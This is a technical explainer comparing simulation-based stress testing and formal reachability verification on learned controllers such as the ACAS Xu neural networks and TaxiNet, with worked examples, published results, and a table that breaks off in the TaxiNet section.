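# Stress Testing and Formal Closed-Loop Verification Compared on the Same Learned Controllers

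## What do stress testing and formal verification each tell you about a learned controller?

A learned controller is a neural network, or some other function fitted to data, that steers a system. At each moment it turns a measurement or a camera image into a command, such as a turn rate or a rudder angle. Engineers check whether such a controller is safe in two broad ways. In stress testing, they run a simulator many times and search for a run that ends badly. In formal verification, they use a mathematical model of the controller and its surroundings to try to prove that no run can end badly. Researchers have tried both on three families of controllers: neural-network versions of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft; TaxiNet, which uses a camera to keep a taxiing aircraft near the centre line; and benchmark policies from reinforcement learning, in which a controller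 is trained by trial and error against a numerical reward.

Stress testing and formal verification have largely separate literatures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers the search for failures at length and excludes formal verification from its scope. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues that MIT Press has announced for November 2026, aims to unite techniques from several fields in one framework.

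### The closed loop

Both methods start from the same description of the problem. Write s for the state of the system (positions, speeds, headings), π for the controller, and x for a disturbance, meaning anything outside the controller's command that affects what happens next: a gust, noise on a pixel, the turn of another aircraft. The dynamics f then give the next state:

s′ = f(s, π(s), x)

The closed loop is the controller and the system it steers, run together over many steps so that each action changes the next input. A camera-based controller receives an image of the state instead of the state itself, and x can corrupt that image.

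Calling a controller "safe" is a definite claim only once someone has specified a set of start states, a set of unsafe states, a horizon T (the number of steps that count) and a disturbance model. The disturbance model defines what may go wrong, either as a set of permitted disturbances or as a probability distribution over them. A failure is then a trajectory that begins in the start set and enters the unsafe set within T steps. For two aircraft, Corso and colleagues give the requirement that they never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally while less than 100 feet apart vertically.

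Much neural-network verification checks the network without modeling the system it controls. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) distinguish "step-wise" checks, which cover a single decision over a range of inputs, from "multi-step" checks, which cover whole trajectories. Step-wise tools are more mature. But a policy can pass a step-wise check at every state and still reach an unsafe state, because small errors accumulate and the policy's own actions determine which states it meets next. For example, proving that a network never commands "straight ahead" with an obstacle in front of it does not prove that the system it controls will avoid collisions.

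A loop small enough to work out by hand illustrates most of the points below. Its state is one number, the signed distance from a centre line. At each step the controller halves the state, then a disturbance x between −1 and 1 is added, so s′ = s/2 + x. The start states run from −1 to 1, and anything more than 1.9 from the line is unsafe. The furthest reachable distances after one, two, three and four steps are 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and 1.9375. The loop is therefore safe for three steps but can become unsafe at the fourth. This happens only if the state starts well to one side and all four disturbances push toward that side, the last two at more than nine tenths of full strength.

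### Searching for failures

Failure search, or falsification, runs simulations, guided or random, to find a trajectory that breaks a safety requirement. The simplest version draws start states and disturbances at random. In the toy loop, with uniform draws, about four runs in a hundred million fail, so a tester who ran a million simulations would have about a 96% chance of finding no failures.

If N runs without a failure are independent draws from the disturbance model, they give a statistical bound on the failure probability. Corso and colleagues derive theirs from Hoeffding's inequality. If the true failure probability were p₀ or more, the chance of seeing N clean runs would be at most 2·exp(−2Np₀²). Under this bound, excluding a failure probability of one in a hundred with 95 per cent confidence takes some 18,400 runs. The bound is loose when no run has failed. The exact condition, (1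 − p₀)ᴺ ≤ 0.05, requires only 299 runs for one in a hundred but about three million for one in a million, so the number of runs still grows quickly for systems whose failures should be very rare.

Testers can improve on uniform random sampling without knowing the controller's internals. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends spreading test cases evenly as a fallback when nobody knows in advance where the failures lie. It builds on adaptive random testing, which assumes that failing cases form contiguous regions and that passing cases cluster too. If so, a new test close to one that passed provides little new information, so the next test should be far from it.

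Guided search also scores each run by how close it came to failure. For collisions, the score is usually the miss distance. For requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time, it is the "robustness", which is positive when a trajectory meets the requirement, small when it only just does, and negative when it does not. An optimiser such as simulated annealing or an evolutionary algorithm then changes the disturbances to lower the score. This works immediately in the toy loop because every outward push moves the state closer to 1.9. But real simulators have many local minima, and Corso and colleagues note that an optimiser that treats the whole disturbance sequence as one object must search a space that grows exponentially with the horizon. Methods that build the sequence step by step handle long horizons better.

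Adaptive stress testing (AST) is one of these. It uses tree search or reinforcement learning to find the most likely disturbances that lead to a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, developed it on prototypes of ACAS X, the family to which ACAS Xu belongs, which they received from the US Federal Aviation Administration. Their reason for caring about likelihood is that in many domains a failure is almost always reachable. An oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no controller could avoid it. A search that returned only such cases would be of little use to a designer. AST therefore solves

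maximise p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(xₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁), subject to sₜ being a failure,

where p(x | s) is the probability (for continuous disturbances, the probability density) of disturbance x in state s.

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so the product has to become a sum. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, use this reward:

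- 0, if the state is a failure;
- log p(x), if the run has not yet ended;
- −α − β · Dist(s), if the run has ended without a failure, where Dist(s) measures how far the final state was from one.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the logarithm is an increasing function, so the failing run with the largest total reward also has the largest product. The constants α and β are very large because otherwise the learning agent could do best by always choosing mild, probable disturbances and accepting a small penalty at the end. Before the agent has found any failure, the distance term lets it tell a near miss from a run that came nowhere near failing. Lee and colleagues' original reward differs in detail (a constant non-negative bonus at failure, minus the miss distance otherwise) but works the same way. Neither version grades failures by severity, so once the search has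 found a failure, all its remaining effort goes into finding a more probable one.

Each extra step multiplies the sequence's probability by another factor, so a short burst of rough disturbances can be more probable than a long run of mild ones. For example, ten steps with probability 0.1 each give 10⁻¹⁰, while twenty steps with probability 0.3 each give about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The "most likely failure" is the single most probable sequence, which may not belong to the most probable kind of failure.

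Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which stores the disturbance sequences tried so far in a tree. From each node, the algorithm follows the branch with the highest sum of its estimated value and a bonus for branches seldom taken. Now and then it adds a new branch, finishes the run from there with random disturbances, and passes the resulting reward back up the tree. They had the collision avoidance software only as a compiled program with hidden internal state, so the search chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing disturbances directly. Replaying the seeds reproduces the run exactly, so the output is a concrete counterexample, meaning a start state and disturbance sequence that make the original controller fail when replayed.

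AST is still used on systems whose internals can't be inspected. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) train an agent to steer several ships at once so that they collide with a vessel that has its own collision avoidance system. The simulator exposes only part of its state, so they give the agent a memory of earlier observations.

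### Bounding every state the loop can reach

Simulation follows single runs, while reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach. Starting from a set of states R₀, it applies the loop to every state under every permitted disturbance and collects the results as R₁. It does the same to R₁ to get R₂, and continues until R_T. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe set, no trajectory fails within the horizon. A single pass covers infinitely many trajectories, including the four in a hundred million that random testing would miss. The formal difference is narrow under Sitorus and colleagues' definitions, in which testing evaluates the requirement on a finite selection of parameters and inputs, and verification proves it for all of them.

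In the toy loop the sets are intervals and the arithmetic is exact. With a neural network inside nonlinear dynamics, the true reachable sets are too complicated to compute exactly, so a verifier approximates them with simpler shapes, such as boxes. If a computed set left out some reachable states, one of them could be unsafe, and a "safe" verdict would guarantee nothing. A set that contains every reachable state, and possibly others, is called an over-approximation. If it misses the unsafe region, so does the true set, and the "safe" verdict holds. Computer scientists call a verifier sound when its "safe" verdicts are always true of the model it analysed. When exact sets can't be computed, forward analysis of this kind has to over-approximate to be sound.

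Rounding intervals outward can cause false alarms, where the verifier cannot prove a region safe although no real trajectory from it fails. Suppose a verifier for the toy loop has to round each interval outward by 0.05 at every step. The slack at each step carries into the next, so the bounds become 1.55, 1.825 and 1.9625. The third bound crosses 1.9, although the true bound at that step is 1.875 and no trajectory fails.

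The amount of slack depends on how much information the verifier keeps about earlier steps. *Closing the Loop* (2026) distinguishes a calculation that bounds each step using only the previous step's bounds from a tighter one that expresses each state in terms of the start state and all earlier disturbances. The tighter calculation takes more compute but preserves correlations across time that the other loses. Splitting the start set into small cells and analysing each one separately also reduces the slack. The cells that pass make up a certified safe region, a set of start states from which a sound verifier has proved that no failure is reachable in its model. Marzari and colleagues point out that, even for the step-wise problem, the number of verification calls needed with splitting grows exponentially in the worst case.

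The same propagation can run backwards from the unsafe set. In the toy loop, a state can pass 1.9 in one step only if it is already beyond 1.8. The corresponding thresholds for the three preceding steps are 1.6, 1.2 and 0.4. Start states between −0.4 and 0.4 are safe for all four steps, and every other start state can fail. Forward analysis of the whole start set would have flagged a possible failure at step four without identifying which start states could lead to it.

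Backward analysis needs more care, because whether to over- or under-approximate depends on what is being proved. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) separates a "may" set, the states from which the loop can reach the target, from a "must" set, the states from which it must. To prove that an aircraft avoids a collision, one over-approximates the "may" set of the collision states, and every state outside it is safe. Proving that the aircraft reaches a goal requires under-approximating the goal's "must" set, since including a state that might not reach the goal would invalidate the proof. According to *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), no scalable algorithm yet solves the backward problem directly. The paper instead computes, for each coordinate of the state, the smallest and largest values from which the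 next step can land in the target. These limits form a box that is guaranteed to contain the true backward set.

### Four verdicts

According to teaching slides from the University of Pennsylvania, a "safe" result from set-based reachability means the system is safe, and an "unsafe" result from simulation means it is unsafe. The opposite result from either method is less conclusive.

| Verdict | How it arises | What one may conclude | About which model |
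|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete failure | A simulated run enters the unsafe set and does so again on replay | The controller fails in at least this case; nothing follows about how common such cases are | The simulator that ran the replay |
| No failure found | A search uses up its budget | After N independent random runs, an upper limit on the failure probability; after a guided search, no such limit | The simulator, with the disturbances that the search could choose |
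| Proved safe | A sound over-approximation stays clear of the unsafe set at every step | No permitted disturbance leads from the start set to a failure within the horizon | The verifier's equations and its disturbance set |
| Inconclusive | The over-approximation touches the unsafe set, or time runs out | Neither safety nor danger; the region deserves a closer look | The verifier's approximation |

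People are most likely to read too much into a stress test when it finds no failure. Corso and colleagues describe a common convention by which a system counts as safe once an adequate exploration has found no failure, so the conclusion depends heavily on what counts as adequate. A guided search also loses the statistical guarantee of plain random testing, because its runs are neither independent nor drawn from the disturbance model. Finding no failure is informative only to the extent that the search is good at finding failures that exist. Falsifier recall measures this ability as the share of a known unsafe set, or of its separate failure types, that the search finds. Measuring it requires already knowing the unsafe set, for example from reachability analysis.

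An inconclusive result often comes with an abstract counterexample, a path to an unsafe state in the verifier's approximate model that may not exist in the original system. Replaying it in the simulator can reveal a concrete failure. If the replay stays safe, the path was spurious, and the verifier can refine its approximation where it went wrong, a procedure called counterexample-guided refinement. Even then, another path from the same region might still fail. An over-approximation can also prove that the system is unsafe when the entire computed set lies inside the unsafe set, because the computed set contains all the true states.

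The table's last column can matter more than the verdict. A simulator can run the actual flight software, including its hidden state, while a verifier needs equations. Lee and colleagues write that exhaustive methods scale badly to large and complex state spaces, so their users often simplify the model or check only part of the system. A proof doesn't cover anything the equations omit. Likewise, a flaw in the simulator could cause a simulated failure.

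Even when they use the same model, the two methods measure different quantities. In the toy loop, 60 per cent of the start states can fail within four steps, but only four random runs in a hundred million do fail. Reachability gives the share of start states from which some permitted sequence of pushes leads to failure, while random testing estimates how often such a sequence occurs by chance. The reachability figure is relevant if an adversary may choose the pushes, and the random-testing figure is relevant for ordinary wind, provided that the test draws pushes from the right distribution.

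### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Conflicting results from a stress test and a verifier on a controller are informative only if both were applied to the same problem, which means six things have to match.

1. The controller. Both methods need the same network weights and the same processing before and after the network. Verifiers sometimes require a smaller network, or state quantization, which means rounding the state to a finite grid before it enters the controller, so that a program can enumerate every possible input. The rounded controller is a different controller unless the tester simulates the rounding too.

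2. The dynamics, including the length of the time step. A verifier's simplified equations and a detailed flight simulator are two plants, and one can be safe where the other is not.

3. The disturbance model. AST needs a probability distribution and reachability needs a bounded set, so this condition is easy to break without noticing. Give the toy loop bell-curve disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.5 and start it at 1. The most likely failure is then a single push of just over 1.4 at the first step, which the verifier's limit of 1 rules out. AST would find a failure within three steps and the verifier would prove there was none, and neither would be mistaken. The size of the limit matters as much as its existence: with pushes of at most 0.9 the toy loop never gets beyond 1.8 and is safe at every horizon.

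4. The start set, and with it the definition of an unsafe state. A search from one typical start state and a proof over a whole region have little to say to each other.

5. The horizon. Three steps and four steps give opposite verdicts in the toy loop.

6. The computing budget. A search that stops after a minute and a verifier that runs for a day differ in more than method. Julian and colleagues took care of this within their own experiment: one version of their search used a neural-network verifier to choose each image disturbance, and the random baseline took the strongest of 5,000 samples, a number they could draw and evaluate in about the same time. Between a search and a full verification the matching is harder, because a search may stop at its first failure while a verifier has to deal with the whole start set. A running time therefore needs a statement of what it bought, whether one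 failure, a map of the unsafe starts or a proof.

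## What did simulation and reachability each find in the neural-network version of ACAS Xu?

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft (the "ownship") how to turn when another aircraft (the "intruder") comes near. Its designers computed scores for each possible advisory across a large grid of encounters and stored them in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that this is too much for older avionics. A later design replaces the table with 45 neural networks, which were trained to approximate its scores and need about 3 megabytes.

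Every second, the controller picks one of the 45 networks based on the previous advisory (five possibilities) and τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine possibilities). The network's five inputs are the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories, and the controller issues the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn), weak left and weak right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right turns at 3 degrees per second.

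The event to avoid is a near mid-air collision, which for this controller means a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet when τ is zero. Researchers often call this a "collision". If both aircraft fly at the same altitude, τ stays at zero and only five of the 45 networks run.

Most verification work on these networks concerns single decisions. One well-known property is that the network commands a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. The annual contest between verification tools described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses ten such properties, in 186 test cases with a limit of 116 seconds each.

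Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the closed loop never reaches a collision. Their assumptions favour the system. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory exactly and at once. The model has no disturbances, so the start state determines the whole encounter, and noise or a slow pilot can't explain a collision. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen had earlier simulated the networks in 1.5 million random encounters with uncertain sensing and control. Bak and Tran give the resulting collision probability as about one in 10,000, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the uncertainty or the controller caused the collisions.

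### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran combined state quantization with backward reachability in a five-step procedure. Quantization rounds the state to a grid, so a program only has to run the network once per cell and doesn't have to analyze the network's layers.

1. Cover the unsafe states. Only relative positions matter, so the intruder sits at the origin and flies due east. The program lists every combination of ownship position within the 500-foot circle, ownship heading, the two speeds and the last advisory. Each combination comes in two versions: "in-plane", where the aircraft share an altitude and τ stays at zero, and "out-of-plane", where τ counts down by one each second. The first grid had cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gives 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 partitions.

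2. Go back one second. The last advisory fixes the turn rate, and for a fixed turn rate the motion is linear in the positions and velocity components. Multiplying by one matrix therefore turns a set of states into exactly the set one second earlier, with no outward rounding. Only the initial partitions are slightly too large, because straight edges have to enclose a curved range of velocities.

3. Keep the states that would really have produced that advisory. There are five candidates for the advisory before it, and each determines which network was running. For each one, the program runs the network on every grid cell that the set touches. It keeps the cells where the output matches the advisory assumed in step 2 and cuts away the rest.

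4. Repeat. If nothing remains, no encounter can end in that partition. If a remaining cell lies wholly beyond 60,760 feet, the edge of the system's operating range, an encounter can begin there, and the program has an abstract counterexample.

5. Replay. The program takes a point from the middle of the set of start states it has found and flies it with the original networks and no rounding. A collision makes the counterexample concrete. If there is no collision, the program halves one of the three grid sizes, taking them in turn, and searches again.

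Bak and Tran prove that this loop ends with either a safety proof that covers only the rounded system or a collision in the original one. If the original system has a small ball of start states that all receive the same advisories and all end in a collision, the ball reaches the unsafe set as an ellipsoid with nonzero volume, because each second of flight is an invertible linear map. With a fine enough grid, a whole partition fits inside that ellipsoid, and every start state traced back from it will collide on replay.

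### The collisions

The first grid was already fine enough. The program usually found an unsafe case in less than a minute, and the aircraft also collided when those starts were replayed with the original networks. Bak and Tran publish the traces of four collisions, two from this attempt and two from later searches over restricted speeds. The last column of the table is calculated from their published start states, assuming both aircraft had flown straight on.

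| Case | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Separation at the end of the trace (ft) | Separation if both had flown straight (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early turn, same altitude | 140 | 1,113 | 309 | about 490 at the closest point |
| Tail chase, same altitude | 114 | 1,100 | 254 | about 4,260 at the closest point |
| Fast ownship, different altitudes | 964 | 1,198 | 499 | about 56,000 when τ reaches zero |
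| Slow intruder, same altitude | 111 | 390 | 471 | about 75 at the closest point |

In the early-turn and slow-intruder cases, the aircraft were on a collision course from the start and the system failed to separate them. In the early-turn case, it commanded a right turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the ownship was too slow to get clear. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this, though it would probably require retraining the networks.

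In the tail chase, the system caused the collision. The intruder approached from behind at nearly ten times the ownship's speed, on a course that would have missed it by most of a mile. The system advised "clear of conflict" for seven seconds, then commanded a weak right turn while the intruder was still 54,540 feet away. It kept the ownship turning right for the next 54 seconds, which took it into the intruder's path.

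Bak and Tran use this case to criticise a common safety measure, which compares the number of near collisions with and without the system over many simulations. A system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The fast-ownship case is another example, though a marginal one, because when τ reached zero the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart, 1.5 feet inside the limit.

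Bak and Tran also identify a likely cause of the collision in the slow-intruder trace, a jump in the network's bearing input. The system commanded a weak left turn for 86 seconds, then switched to a strong right turn when the intruder passed directly behind the ownship. At that point the bearing jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. These two values describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

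### The range it could prove safe

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the ownship to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They proved the rounded system safe for every permitted intruder speed, using cells of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The proof required 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors.

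In the next range down, 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the rounded system was still safe when both aircraft shared an altitude, but not when one was climbing or descending towards the other. Bak and Tran refined the grid until the aircraft also collided in a replay on the original networks, which produced the case at 964.1 feet per second.

The proof would apply directly to an aircraft whose controller included the rounding step. Bak and Tran recommend such a design for certification, although it reduces performance, usually by a small amount. The original networks, which lack the rounding step, have no known collisions in this speed range, but they have not been proved safe there.

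The model also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that meet head-on at 1,200 feet per second each close at 2,400 feet per second and cross the 1,000-foot circle in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through each other between checks. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets could extend the analysis to continuous time. The gap between checks weakens only the proof of safety, since two aircraft that are too close at a check really are too close.

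### Three hundred million random encounters

Bak and Tran also ran random simulations of the same model, with 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters in-plane and another 100 batches out-of-plane. Each encounter began with the intruder between 60,760 and 63,160 feet away. They drew the bearing, the heading and both speeds uniformly from their full ranges. For the out-of-plane runs, they also drew a starting τ between 25 and 160 seconds.

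In-plane batches averaged 17.07 collisions each, so a single batch would almost certainly expose the problem, and about 260,000 runs would expose it with 95 per cent probability. Out-of-plane batches averaged 0.07 collisions. One such batch has about a 7 per cent chance (1 − e^−0.07) of containing any collision, and a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one requires some 64 million runs. That figure is rough because it is based on only seven collisions in 100 batches, a count consistent with a requirement anywhere between about 30 million and 160 million runs.

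Plain simulation would therefore have shown that the networks are unsafe, at least in-plane, but it revealed much less of where they are unsafe than reachability did.

| Most extreme speed in any collision found (ft/s) | Random simulation, 150 million runs per setting | Backward reachability with replay |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest ownship, in-plane | 452.3 | 881.6 |
| Slowest intruder, in-plane | 927.6 | 390.1 |
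| Fastest ownship, out-of-plane | 343.0 | 964.1 |

At least one of the published in-plane figures for the intruder must be wrong. The paper gives the intruder speeds in these collisions a mean of 997.8, a standard deviation of 147.5 and a minimum of 927.6. But with that mean and minimum, and a permitted maximum of 1,200, the standard deviation can't be above about 119. The sentence that introduces these figures also swaps "low" and "high", since the numbers show slow ownships and fast intruders. The ownship speeds are consistent, with a mean of 133.4 and a standard deviation of 43.0, and they support the same conclusion. The collision at 881.6 feet per second shows that an ownship above 500 feet per second is not safe from an intruder that flies straight, though an engineer who had only the in-plane simulations might have decided that it was.

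Uniform sampling is a weak test, though, because most runs never come close to a collision, with or without the system. With the intruder at a random bearing about 62,000 feet away, only about one encounter in 390 would bring the aircraft within 500 feet of each other if both flew straight. A guided search would have used the near misses to choose its next start states.

AST in its usual form would not have been the natural choice either, because it is best at choosing disturbances step by step and this model has none. AST also favours probable failures, which makes no difference if every start state is equally likely. A better comparison would be an optimiser that varies the five or six numbers of the start state to reduce the miss distance. Its performance is hard to predict, because the miss distance can jump wherever a small change in the start state changes an advisory. Bak and Tran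 did not try such an optimiser, and they report no running time for the simulations, so the methods can't be compared at equal running time.

### What AST found in the lookup-table versions

The AST results for this family of systems come from controllers that still used lookup tables. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS Xa, the version for large manned aircraft, which tells pilots to climb or descend rather than to turn. In their simulator, every aircraft carries the system. Pilots respond to a first advisory after five seconds and to later ones after three, and AST's search controls how they fly when they are not following an advisory.

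Lee and colleagues took 100 two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of US air traffic, with start states likely to lead to trouble, and ran 2,000 search iterations on each. They found a near collision in 18. For the other 82, they say that either no near collision was reachable or the search missed it.

Timing caused several of the failures. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the system issued its advisory but before the pilots responded, so the pilot told to climb began the climb from below the other aircraft. Other failures needed a very fast turn, a sudden dive towards the other aircraft, or a pilot who flew against the advisory before obeying it. Lee and colleagues regard most of these as extremely rare in practice.

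The search found near collisions in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Some revealed a design problem. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. The system then gave all three the same climb rate, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

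Lee and colleagues also compared AST with direct random sampling on the same two-aircraft setup, with the same amount of time on the same laptop. AST found more near collisions as the time increased, while random sampling found none at any time limit they tried. This is good reason to think that Bak and Tran's random baseline understates what stress testing can do, although Lee and colleagues used a different simulator and controller.

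The group also developed differential AST, which looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. It runs two copies of the simulator on the same random seeds, one with the system under test and one with a baseline. The reward is high when the first copy ends in a near collision and the second stays well clear of one. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS Xa with TCAS, the collision avoidance system that airliners already carried. They searched 2,700 encounters with each system as the one under test, and kept the ten paths with the highest reward in each case.

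| System under test | Baseline | Paths with a near collision in the tested system only | Encounters that produced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | TCAS | 28 of 27,000 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS Xa | 39 of 27,000 | 22 |

ACAS Xa alerts later than TCAS, which spares pilots many unnecessary alarms. In some encounters with high vertical speeds, that delay left too little time to respond. TCAS sometimes reversed its advice just as the aircraft crossed in altitude. The counts are not failure rates, because they depend on where the search concentrates, but ordinary simulation also favored ACAS Xa. On one set of about six million encounters, the probability of a near collision was 1.74 in 10,000 with ACAS Xa and 2.18 in 10,000 with TCAS.

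Bak and Tran don't report replaying their collisions on the original lookup table, so it isn't clear whether compressing the table into networks introduced the tail-chase behaviour or the table already had it. Differential AST could also answer this question, by using the networks as the system under test and the table as the baseline to search for failures that compression created. No published study appears to have done this, or to have run AST and closed-loop reachability on the same compressed networks.

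### Horizontal CAS and other closed-loop proofs

In an earlier paper, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built HorizontalCAS, a simpler open-source imitation of ACAS Xu, and proved it safe with the ownship's speed fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. HorizontalCAS consists of 40 networks, each with five hidden layers of 25 neurons, half as many per layer as in the ACAS Xu networks.

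Their analysis runs forwards in time, using a method they had set out a few months earlier in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019). They divided the possible positions and headings into 74.1 million cells and used a network verifier called Reluval to find every advisory each network could give in each cell. That took 14.8 billion queries and 227 processor-hours. They then assumed that any of a cell's advisories could be given at any point in it, drew a box around all the states that could follow a second later, and marked every cell the box touched.

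With exact turn rates and an intruder that flies straight, no collision cell was reachable when τ reached zero. The reachable set stopped changing 115 seconds later. Once one step adds nothing new, no later step can, so the proof holds for all later times. The proof guarantees a separation of at least 1,046 feet.

The margin disappeared quickly when Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed the assumptions. Small deviations in the turn rates let the computed set reach a collision, though networks retrained to alert more readily tolerated deviations of 0.2 degrees per second. The proof also failed when both aircraft had the same speed, and when the position estimates could be wrong by up to 5 per cent of the range. They attributed the equal-speed failure to over-approximation, which let the computed intruder get closer than a real one could. With sensor error, many cells allowed both a strong left and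 a strong right turn, so the computed aircraft could keep reversing until it met the intruder.

Bak and Tran repeated the fixed-speed analysis on the larger ACAS Xu networks and proved the rounded system safe in 60.6 seconds. Their server had 128 virtual processors, so the run used up to about 2.2 processor-hours, about a hundredth of the 227 that the earlier proof took. Julian and Kochenderfer's proof holds for the networks without rounding, because Reluval bounds a network's output at every point of a cell. Bak and Tran ran each network at only one point per cell, so their proof covers only the rounded system. When a proof fails, however, their method leads to a start state that someone can replay, while the forward method identifies only a cell that may be unsafe.

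The fixed speeds also made the problem easier. In all four of Bak and Tran's published collisions the intruder is faster than the ownship, but in HorizontalCAS it is slower. Julian and Kochenderfer say that their method can't guarantee safety against an intruder that can match or outmanoeuvre the ownship, because such an intruder could chase the ownship into a collision.

Julian and Kochenderfer also used reachability to study a vertical system, VerticalCAS, modelled on early versions of ACAS Xa. With a pilot delay of three seconds, the computed reachable set contained many near collisions because the networks kept reversing their advice while the pilot was still carrying out the previous instruction. A rule against repeated reversals removed all of them. Lee and colleagues used AST and found the same mechanism in simulated runs of TCAS. In one run, the pilots' delayed responses made the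 aircraft cross in altitude three times before the near collision.

Clavière and colleagues analysed the five same-altitude networks of ACAS Xu with a method that bounds the aircraft's positions throughout each second, not only at the once-a-second checks. Their encounters are much shorter than Bak and Tran's, however. The intruder first appears at 8,000 feet, with the ownship flying at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600. Head-on, that leaves less than six seconds before the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other. Bak and Tran's encounters begin beyond 60,760 feet, so the two analyses address different questions about the same networks.

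Recent work on the 45 networks has largely returned to analyzing single decisions. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), for example, computes upper and lower bounds on the probability that a network violates one of the ten standard properties. There appears to be no closed-loop result on these networks from 2025 or 2026, which leaves Bak and Tran's 2022 closed-loop analysis as the most complete.

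## Why did stress testing fail the TaxiNet taxiing controller while verification passed it?

Boeing built the original TaxiNet, an experimental system for taxiing by camera. Researchers then trained a much smaller network, sometimes called TinyTaxiNet, for the same task. Two studies of it seem to contradict each other. In 2020, Julian and colleagues used AST and found sequences of slightly altered images that steer the aircraft off the runway. A year later, Katz, Corso, Strong and Kochenderfer proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from most start states.

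Both results can be right because the two studies allowed different images. AST could change every pixel separately by a small amount, while the proof covered only the images that one generative network can produce. The studies also used different control laws and models of the aircraft.

### The taxiing task

In the commercial flight simulator X-Plane 11, a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxis at 5 metres per second. Once a second, the program takes a colour frame from a camera on the right wing, crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, and converts the rest to greyscale. It then divides the picture into 128 boxes and averages the 16 brightest pixels in each to produce an image of 8 by 16 pixels. It shifts the pixel values so their mean is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the network less sensitive to lighting.

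The network estimates two numbers from this image: the distance d from the centre line and the heading error θ, the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's. A fixed rule turns them into a rudder command:

r = 0.015d + 0.008θ

The network has 32 ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. Julian and colleagues kept the number low so that a verifier could analyse the network quickly. A run fails if the aircraft gets more than 10 metres from the centre line.

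The controller did well in 400 ordinary simulations that Julian and colleagues ran, a hundred in each of four cloud conditions, at random times between 9 am and 3 pm. The aircraft started up to 5 metres off the line and up to 20 degrees off course. After 20 seconds it was never more than 1.015 metres from the line or more than 2 degrees off course. With no failures in 400 random runs, the exact formula gives a failure probability of at most about 0.75 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but only for those starts, times and clouds.

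### Searching over one number instead of 128

In this task, a disturbance is a change to 128 pixels. Tree search can't explore that many dimensions, so Julian and colleagues used Marabou, a neural-network verifier, to choose the pattern. They limited the change in each pixel to δ and asked whether any image within that limit raises the rudder command by at least ε. Marabou either returns such an image or proves that none exists. They asked about ten values of ε in parallel and narrowed the range each time until they found the largest possible increase in the command to within 0.003, and the image that causes it. The same procedure finds the largest decrease.

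AST then has to choose only one number per second, δ, whose sign sets the direction of the push and whose size sets its strength. In principle this loses very little, because the noise affects the aircraft only through the rudder command. The commands that noise of a given size can produce form a continuous range between the two that Marabou finds, and AST can reach the ones in between with smaller values of δ.

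With two options per step, a full-strength push in either direction, the tree search gave these results. The last two columns are explained below.

| Largest pixel change δ | Seconds to failure | Published log-likelihood | Log-likelihood with δ in pixel units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | no failure found | – | – |
| 0.027 | no failure found | – | – |
| 0.028 | 26 | −125.8 | −6.1 |
| 0.029 | 24 | −123.0 | −12.5 |
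| 0.035 | 21 | −147.9 | −51.2 |
| 0.040 | 11 | −98.1 | −47.5 |

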